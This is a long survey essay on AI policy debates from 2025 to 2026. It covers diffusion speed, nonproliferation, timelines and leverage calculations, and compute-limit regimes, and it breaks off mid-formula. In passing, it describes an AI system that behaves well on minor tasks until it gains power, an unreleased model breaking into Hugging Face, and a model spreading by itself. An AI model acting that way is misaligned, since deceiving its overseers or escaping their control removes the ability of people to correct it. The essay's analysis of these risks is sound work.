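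They first argue that new technologies spread slowly. Researchers may invent a better method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. Organisations have even more reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

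If AI spreads slowly, people keep their influence over it for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of that influence to lie with those who use AI or defend against its misuse. In their example, a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketing email from one meant to steal passwords, so training it to refuse such requests either fails to stop the criminal or blocks honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether or not the criminal used AI. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening orders for dangerous materials.

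Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and ordinary regulation to prevent many accidents. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. But people argued for years about whether social media's algorithms had caused particular harms, so companies had less to lose from carelessness and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early.

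They also doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own forecast is wrong. They mainly recommend resilience, which means building a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that policymakers would have to "react nimbly" to effects that nobody could foresee. Resilience prepares a society to react, and people have to pay for it before the shock.

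### Restricting access to powerful AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most nonproliferation policies, which try to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build it, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If a thief stole a model, or a rival worked out how to build one, a society that had relied on these limits would have little else to protect it.

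Restrictions could also leave most products running on a few companies' models, and an attacker who found a weakness in one model could exploit it in every product that used it. Malicious programs spread quickly in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows.

Depending on one defence is dangerous, but that is a reason to add others rather than give up the first. A government could restrict a dangerous model for six months while hospitals and power companies repaired their systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But they expect open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones within months, so they would make improving defences the priority.

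Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that a badly behaved system would fail early. But a system that could tell minor tasks from important ones might behave well until it had power. They call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but companies sometimes release products before solving such problems.

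Slow adoption also does not protect against a model that causes harm before its release. In 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to come mainly from how people deploy AI, so they thought the speed of progress in the laboratory mattered less.

### How slowly AI was spreading in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, and that by early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, though the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

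The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point about an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor added that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did.

The wider economy still supported Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed with them about AI's risks but agreed about jobs. According to them, he noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but later depart from the path of earlier technologies. A year or two of ordinary economic figures can't settle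 that disagreement.

AI companies have changed much faster. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had made about two years of progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share offering documents that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

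This is a serious exception to slow diffusion, because faster AI research can improve the models everyone else uses. Hospitals and factories would still need time to adopt them. The METR study also shows that waiting for public evidence can be hard. METR said Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the published version because it might help competitors.

Narayanan now attaches a condition to his forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a sudden break with the past. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

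By November Narayanan and Kapoor had joined Bommasani to found a research organisation, STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly while people and organisations change more slowly. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones.

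A government that accepts Narayanan's condition needs to learn about a sudden break early enough to change its policy. The first signs would probably appear inside AI companies, so such a government has a strong reason to adopt the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want.

### Attackers and defenders

Slow diffusion offers little protection against criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator before using AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been far better at it than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. These programs ended up helping defenders, who had better access to their own systems and could search them first.

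But defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may take months to do so, for the same reasons that it takes years to adopt new software. If AI halves the time attackers need and the hospital's repairs stay as slow as before, the hospital is in more danger, even if it has the same AI tools as the attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate, which the American government does badly.

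An early start on resilience therefore matters more than the phrase "normal technology" might suggest. If defences take five years to build, a government that begins after the first major attack won't have them until five years after it starts.

### When the cost of delay multiplies

How much evidence a government should ask for also depends on how fast harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares AI with systems such as financial markets and power networks, in which many parts affect each other and a small failure can cascade. For example, a power cut can disable internet equipment, and the loss of the internet can cause more power cuts. AI could add to such dangers because many products depend on the same few models and more of them are being connected to important services.

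In a hypothetical case, a fault spreads between AI agents and doubles the number of affected systems every day, starting with one. Each system costs 1 unit to repair, and restricting the agents stops the spread but costs 10 units a day. The fault has reached 8 systems on day 3 and 1,024 on day 10. Acting on day 3 instead of day 10 costs 70 units in extra restrictions and avoids 1,016 in repairs, so acting early is worthwhile if officials think the chance that the fault is real is more than about 7%. If the fault reached only one new system a day, the same delay would add 7 repairs, and officials should wait even if they were certain the fault was real.

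Fast-spreading harm therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence. For example, the paper suggests that regulators could tighten safety standards after the first worrying results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for the final report. It also warns that the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders works best before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it. After that, a government may be paying for a closure that no longer helps.

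The argument applies only to harms that spread this way. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time can do a lot of damage, but the damage doesn't double each day. Precautions can also do growing harm if they delay a security tool while attackers improve. The paper recommends that regulators consider how closely a system connects to others, which is a sensible way to decide where to act early. The paper doesn't show what share of AI risks spread this way.

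Some rules can be written early but take effect only when there is evidence of a problem. After a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed, American markets adopted new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. A similar mechanism for AI agents could stop a cascading failure before officials could meet to discuss it.

### Measures that suit both forecasts

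Narayanan and Kapoor sorted policies by whether each would still help if AI turned out to be much more dangerous than they expect. The table shows the results of the same test for six measures.

| Measure | If AI changes society slowly | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals which harms are common | May reveal a warning shot |
| Independent audits | Check companies' claims about their products | May find dangerous abilities before release |
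| Whistleblower protection | Exposes hidden harm to customers or workers | Exposes dangers known only inside a company |
| Licences for powerful models | Give a few companies more power | Keep the number of developers small enough to watch |
| Open-weight releases | Increase competition and help defenders | Put dangerous models beyond recall |
| Several competing regulators | Limit the damage from one regulator's mistakes | Make a fast, united response harder |

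The first three measures are useful under either forecast and produce the evidence that Bommasani and his co-authors wanted. Researchers agree on them, but that has not been enough to get them adopted nationally in the United States. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for outside safety researchers.

Compromise is harder on the other three, because the same policy can reduce one danger and increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open-weight models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. Changing course is difficult with open-weight models, since a government can stop future releases but can't recall copies that people already have.

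Restrictions are easier to undo, at least in law. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep expanding any new power to control AI. But court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back one of their examples, the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Someone unsure which forecast is right therefore has some reason to favor delaying the release of the most dangerous models, even if most open-weight models do more good than harm.

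## What can be left for later, and how leverage depends on when AI arrives, 2025 to 2026

People who want to wait before acting on AI risk usually hope for better evidence. Some who expect superintelligence hope instead that AI will solve most problems for them. They reason that if superintelligence pursues aims its developers did not intend, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it does what people want, they can ask it to solve their other problems. So they conclude that alignment is the only thing worth working on now.

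In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later. But they think many problems can't wait, because they expect events to move faster than institutions can.

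An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If the trends last until AI does as much research as people do, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, with people thinking no faster than before. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

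### Problems that AI would help with too late

A problem may arrive before AI can help with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since a group that already has some power and willing AI assistants has an easier task than AI systems acting alone. Others could not then use superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group would control it. Sometimes people could delay the problem. For instance, countries could agree not to settle other star systems until AI has helped them work out how to share them.

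Early precedents can last a long time. Countries are now developing norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. But a precedent helps only if countries respect it. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

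Some preparations take years even with excellent advice. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them. Political terms also last years, so whoever is in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments that want AI's help in a crisis have to change the rules that restrict its use before the crisis starts.

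AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for careless ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union to do this together. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. Their leverage clearly falls with time, but they are only one group, and a regulator's leverage over the same companies could rise in the meantime.

Agreements may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will gain from them. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner takes everything. China would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because it would gain more from the first fifth than from the last. If the value of a share is its square root, for example, guaranteeing China 20% and the United States 80% raises China's expected value from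 0.20 to 0.45 and America's from 0.80 to 0.89. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign an agreement before the race is decided, but the winner would have no reason to share afterward.

The bargain fails if both sides are too confident. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will refuse any share below 64%, and they can't both have that much. American officials who expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for many years had a similar reason not to compromise in 1946. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that a promise to share would be very hard to make credible, since the winner could break it.

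### How much to leave for later

Researchers at Forethought would postpone more than MacAskill and Moorhouse would. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), they recommend concentrating on decisions that people will face before humanity has about 100 times today's capacity for research on AI strategy. They guess that reaching that capacity will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Until then, they would work on questions such as how AI might weaken checks on political power, and put off designing laws for living alongside superintelligent agents. They would also postpone most work on space, one of the areas where MacAskill and Moorhouse see an opportunity closing.

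A commenter on the post replied that uncertainty weakens this argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, making today's work almost worthless, and a 50% chance that it will do nothing useful in time. Working on the question today is then worth about half as much as it would be if AI were certain not to help. If the chance of help is 90%, today's work is worth about a tenth as much. A researcher's best topic is often more than twice as valuable as their next best, so a 50% chance of help shouldn't always make them switch.

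The same reasoning applies to dividing effort across a whole field. If each doubling of work on a question is equally valuable, a question with a 50% chance of later help should get half as much work as an equally important one with no chance of it, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. Even a tenth may be far more than the quick first look that the Forethought researchers recommended for questions they would postpone.

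One of the researchers agreed with the arithmetic but thought that the chance of help could easily exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space before anyone reached the moon. The commenter answered that outsiders might not have access to the best AI, that AI's engineering skills might improve long before its philosophical ones, and that new ideas need time to spread. These are good reasons for doubt. AI has so far improved fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and few strategic questions have answers like that.

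Another commenter pointed out that thinking is only part of preparation. Defences against engineered diseases, for instance, take time to build even after people know what to build. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for research that AI could do quickly and that nobody needs before AI has done it.

Leaving problems for AI to solve later may still require work now. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers a plan to build human-level AI and have it solve the remaining problems. The plan would require people to either pause AI development before an intelligence explosion or solve everything in the time between AI becoming very useful and AI gaining total control. Anyone relying on a pause should lay the groundwork for it now.

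A reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raised the more basic objection that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned at all. In that case, preventing takeover would come before all the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse include takeover among the dangers to prepare for now. But the less likely people are to solve alignment, the less they gain from preparing for a world where it has been solved.

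### Leverage if AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045

How much people can usefully leave for later also depends on how soon AI arrives. MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined this in January 2026 in the Forethought note on short timelines. They call the benefit of preventing AI takeover "takeover impact", which is larger when a future without takeover is worth more. They call the benefit of improving that future "trajectory impact", which is larger when takeover is less likely.

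If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, the earliest of their three dates, a leading American company will very likely have developed it, and the world will look much as it does today. Few governments will have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement will cover the most advanced systems. Progress will then probably be very rapid, leaving little time to use human-level AI for safety research before superintelligence arrives.

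By 2035, today's AI will have had about a decade to spread through the economy, and governments will be more used to it. The United States will probably still lead, but other companies may have overtaken the current leaders, perhaps after a slump. MacAskill and Taylor think China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead by 2045. They expect progress after automation to be slower in the later scenarios, partly because software is easier to improve quickly than chip production.

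The earliest date still looked possible in August 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. At 75% of that pace, coding would be fully automated by mid-2027. Automating all AI research would take longer. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

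MacAskill and Taylor then estimated the value of a future without takeover for each date. They assumed that most of the possible value lies in a nearly ideal future, and multiplied together the chances of avoiding four obstacles to it. Each cell in the table gives Taylor's estimate, then MacAskill's, both rounded. Each chance is conditional on avoiding takeover and the obstacles in the rows above.

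| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reflect well and reach good bargains | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

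By these figures, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and about 55% to 90% more than if it arrives in 2045. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower the top of the second range from about 90% to 75%, but wouldn't change the ranking of the dates.

Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.27 in that scenario, so the cut is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. In the 2027 scenario, where the future is worth 0.21, they would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points to do as much good, or about 1.5 points by MacAskill's figures. Someone who could cut it by more than that has more leverage if AI arrives early.

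They would also have to consider how likely each date is. If they thought 2035 was twice as likely as 2027, the early scenario would deserve their effort only if they could cut the risk there by about 2.6 to 3 points.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. If AI comes by 2027, people who already understand the problem will be scarce, since newcomers won't have time to learn. Those who do understand it should therefore focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. Money is harder to use quickly. A funder with tens of billions of dollars would struggle to find enough good projects in so short a time, so MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to focus on the possibility that AI arrives closer to 2035.

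Time also lets resources grow. According to MacAskill and Taylor, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two to six times larger between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other funders would probably spend more by then, and the remaining risk might be smaller, so each extra dollar could achieve less.

Trajectory impact is a reason to focus on scenarios where AI arrives later. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely in those scenarios, partly because slower progress would let people use weaker AI they trust to monitor stronger AI. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives in 2027 and 80% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement in the future's value is then worth a third more in the later case. They are unsure whether improvements would be easier or harder to make by then, and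 only tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on later dates. They add that today's AI might be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which would make an early arrival less dangerous than it seems.

Taylor's estimates of the future's value are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mostly because MacAskill doubts that people with good enough values will have power. This difference affects the choice between these two kinds of work, so people who agree about which date to prepare for can still disagree strongly about how to prepare. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%. Raising the future's value by one point then does about three times as much good as cutting takeover risk by one point under Taylor's 2035 estimate, and about twelve times as much under MacAskill's.

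### The assumptions about China

MacAskill and Taylor say the main reason the future looks worse on long timelines is that authoritarian governments, such as China's, would have more influence. Taylor gave China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Both thought that if China won, there would be about a 50% risk of fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything. If the United States won, Taylor put that risk at 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045.

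China may well catch up as it learns to make advanced chips, and its industry could have an advantage if progress comes to depend on building more chips. It is much harder to predict what the Chinese or US government will be like in 2045. Someone making a similar forecast about the Soviet Union in 1972 would have had to allow for its dissolution by 1991. The United States could change too, and so could the balance between the two countries.

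The explicit estimates about China also explain only a small part of the result. Taylor put the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power at 80% for 2035 and 75% for 2045. Most of the gap comes from the last two rows of estimates, which cover people's values and how well they reflect. Taylor called the figures there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about how well people would reflect. China affects those guesses too, but not always in the same direction. For instance, MacAskill noted that tight control of information might protect people from harmful ideas spread by AI.

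Another large assumption is that only a nearly ideal future has much value. Someone who thinks a peaceful and prosperous but imperfect world would have most of the value of an ideal one might find much smaller differences between the dates.

MacAskill and Taylor had little confidence in their figures and considered the method more important. They began by expecting later arrival to be better, changed their minds while making the estimates, and wrote that estimates made on another day could easily have favoured 2027. The method shows that a higher risk of takeover isn't enough to make short timelines the best ones to focus on, but the figures are too uncertain to show which arrival date deserves the most focus.

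### Leverage by arrival date and by year of work

Even if leverage is higher when AI comes soon, leverage does not necessarily fall every year. MacAskill and Taylor compared worlds in which AI arrives at different times, while claims that influence declines are about work done at different times in the *same* world. The table gives invented values for an hour of work.

| Year of the work | If AI arrives in 2028 | If AI arrives in 2036 |
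|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 4 |
| 2030 | Too late | 5 |
| 2034 | Too late | 9 |

An hour of work in 2026 is worth more if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2036. But if AI arrives in 2036, work becomes more valuable as that year approaches, perhaps because researchers will have learned what to do.

Someone choosing when to work has to consider both. If there is a 30% chance that AI arrives in 2028 and a 70% chance that it arrives in 2036, an hour of work in 2026 is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. An hour in 2034 is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance of arrival in 2028 rises to 40%, an hour in 2026 is worth 6.4 and an hour in 2034 is worth 5.4. A deadline can therefore justify acting early even when leverage is rising.

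If entrenchment or crowding reduced the value of later work from 4 in 2026 to 1 in 2034, acting early would be better however likely the early date was. Such a drop would be evidence that leverage declines, but MacAskill and Taylor's totals don't show one. Some of their reasons support a decline, such as their expectation that safety researchers will lose access to the leading AI projects. Others, such as better knowledge and more money, support an increase.

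### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) advised people to plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median forecast was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years.

Forecasters known for short timelines can still consider a wide range of dates plausible. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

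Ord warned ministers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date for AI's arrival they like. A mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year can't ignore it just because experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet. The town might need an evacuation plan for next year and earthworks to divert lava from a later eruption. Ord doesn't think waiting for experts to agree would help, because he expects the uncertainty about AI to last until only crude responses are possible.

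He recommended hedging, meaning that early arrival should get a larger share of effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thought governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more. But people already working on AI safety were hedging strongly, and he worried that some were going further and betting on early arrival.

Hedging against early AI needs a limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual argument for hedging, that preparing too little could be much worse than preparing too much. But the review warns that people could use this argument to justify almost any amount of spending, since every extra precaution can be linked to some possible catastrophe. Money spent on unlikely scenarios also can't be spent on present problems. Planners still have to estimate how much each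 precaution would help.

Ord pointed out that the world may be very different if AI arrives in 2035. Nine years before he wrote, neither the transformer nor the large language models built on it existed. By 2035, mass unemployment might have made strict AI laws popular, and American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. AI safety advocates might also have lost credibility because the changes they warned about had not yet come. Ord therefore advised advocates to consider policies that look impossible today, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

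### Slow projects

If AI could arrive over a long range of dates, projects that take years to pay off can also be worthwhile. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Ord also mentioned AI governance, a field that a colleague was trying to start about ten years earlier and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Because both projects succeeded, they show how much a slow project can grow but give little evidence of how often such projects fail.

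Ord had once thought it was too late to write another book about existential risk. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%. He guessed that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time once they accounted for AI timelines. He acknowledged that direct work on safety has an extra advantage now because few people are doing it.

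A reader of the essay agreed that timelines are uncertain but thought most people should still focus on AI arriving early. He considered early arrival more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less would have changed by then. He also gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all AI research within five years.

Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts of when AI will arrive. In an invented example, a quick project is worth 3 if AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years and 2 if it arrives later.

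| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The slow project is better under Ord's estimate and the quick one is better under the reader's, even though both people could accept the same values for the work. If the slow project were worth 10 when it succeeded, it would be the better choice even at 50%. A large organisation can run both, and one person with a rare opportunity to do either can reasonably specialise.

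The reader also argued that work done in case AI comes early usually remains useful if it comes late, and does little harm. Someone else doubted this, because AI companies have used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves in the hope of making it safe. If that speeds up the race, preparing for AI to come early helps make it come early, much as Collingridge's energy planners created the demand they had predicted.

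## Whether governments could still restrain AI development, 2026

A government that follows Ord's advice and plans for a wide range of dates may postpone strict limits on AI until it has better evidence of danger. That works only if it can still impose the limits by then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose this ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where his colleague Nate Soares favours shutting down advanced AI development. But the ability also matters for milder policies, because a government that wants to slow AI down or make companies use particular safety methods still needs to know who is training which AI systems.

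### What governments would have to control

Barnett starts from a regime he thinks could work. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres where devices check that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden run, and they would let chip factories supply only those data centres. They would also restrict research that would weaken the limit, and inspect each other. People could keep using existing AI systems.

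The regime concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to police than running one. Barnett's figures are that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines. A government can order a company to delete a dangerous model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy survives.

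Barnett describes fifteen ways the regime could fail, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring devices | Too many existing chips go missing; chip production spreads | |
| Training limits | | Developers train one model across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less compute |
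| Dangerous models | | | Someone creates one; someone releases one; a model spreads by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society depends on AI or supports its development; relations between states change | |

Three of the four reversible failures are political. Voters can replace a government that gave in to lobbying, and a state may admit inspectors it once refused if it becomes frightened. But researchers can't unlearn a better algorithm, so if campaigners lose a vote and win a few years later, the same law may achieve less.

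A reversible failure can also cause an irreversible one. Barnett thinks company influence makes states more likely to refuse inspection, and that refusal may lead directly to someone creating a dangerous model. His ratings are judgements, and he admits that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks, but a weaker one for precautions with serious drawbacks, because the unknown point may also be a long way off.

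### How algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how many years that number would take to fall, if nothing else changes.

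| Chips needed | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Going from 100,000 chips to 100 is a 1,000-fold reduction, which would take log 1,000 ÷ log 3 = 6.3 years at the low rate and log 1,000 ÷ log 60 = 1.7 years at the high rate. After a president's four-year term, the run would still need about 1,200 chips at the low rate. At the high rate, one chip would be more than enough, so a policy that is sensible at the low rate could be useless.

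Barnett does not explain why the estimates differ so widely, but part of the reason is probably that researchers measure different things. An estimate near the low end is based on how well language models predict text. An estimate based on the compute needed to reach a certain score in coding or mathematics would also include the effects of better training data and of practice on problems with checkable answers. These can raise a score quickly without much improving how well a model predicts ordinary text.

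Scale may matter too, because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, one commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a new method cut the compute needed for a 100,000-chip run tenfold but for a 100-chip run only twofold, an estimate based on the leading companies would overstate a small group's gains, and the limit would last longer than the table shows.

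Better chips and longer training runs on fewer chips would also shorten the time restraint could last. 100 chips running for a year do about as many calculations as 400 running for three months. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. They could regularly interview leading researchers, which may be feasible because few people can advance the most capable models. Interviews would not help much once AI systems could do the research.

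Companies can also improve a model's abilities without a larger training run. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws with compute thresholds would become less effective if pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, stopped driving progress. At the time, the gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Large runs still mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI had one planned, but other sources of progress have become more important.

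Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe several ways an AI system can become more capable without a better model. A company can let a model work on a problem for longer, connect it to better tools or give it data that its developer never had. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would keep rules for models but add rules for AI agents and for companies that rent out computing power.

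DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, so the example also shows that using more computing power to run a model can narrow closed models' lead. If open-weight models catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model has only months to stop someone from publishing the weights of a model with the same ability.

### How long the largest developers stay ahead

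Governments can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of small groups, so their leverage depends partly on how long the large companies keep their lead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the lead will eventually shrink, even if the largest companies keep increasing their spending exponentially.

In one comparison, a small developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while a large developer starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the large developer's grows 14-fold.

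Their measure of a model's error is its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They use the formula

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

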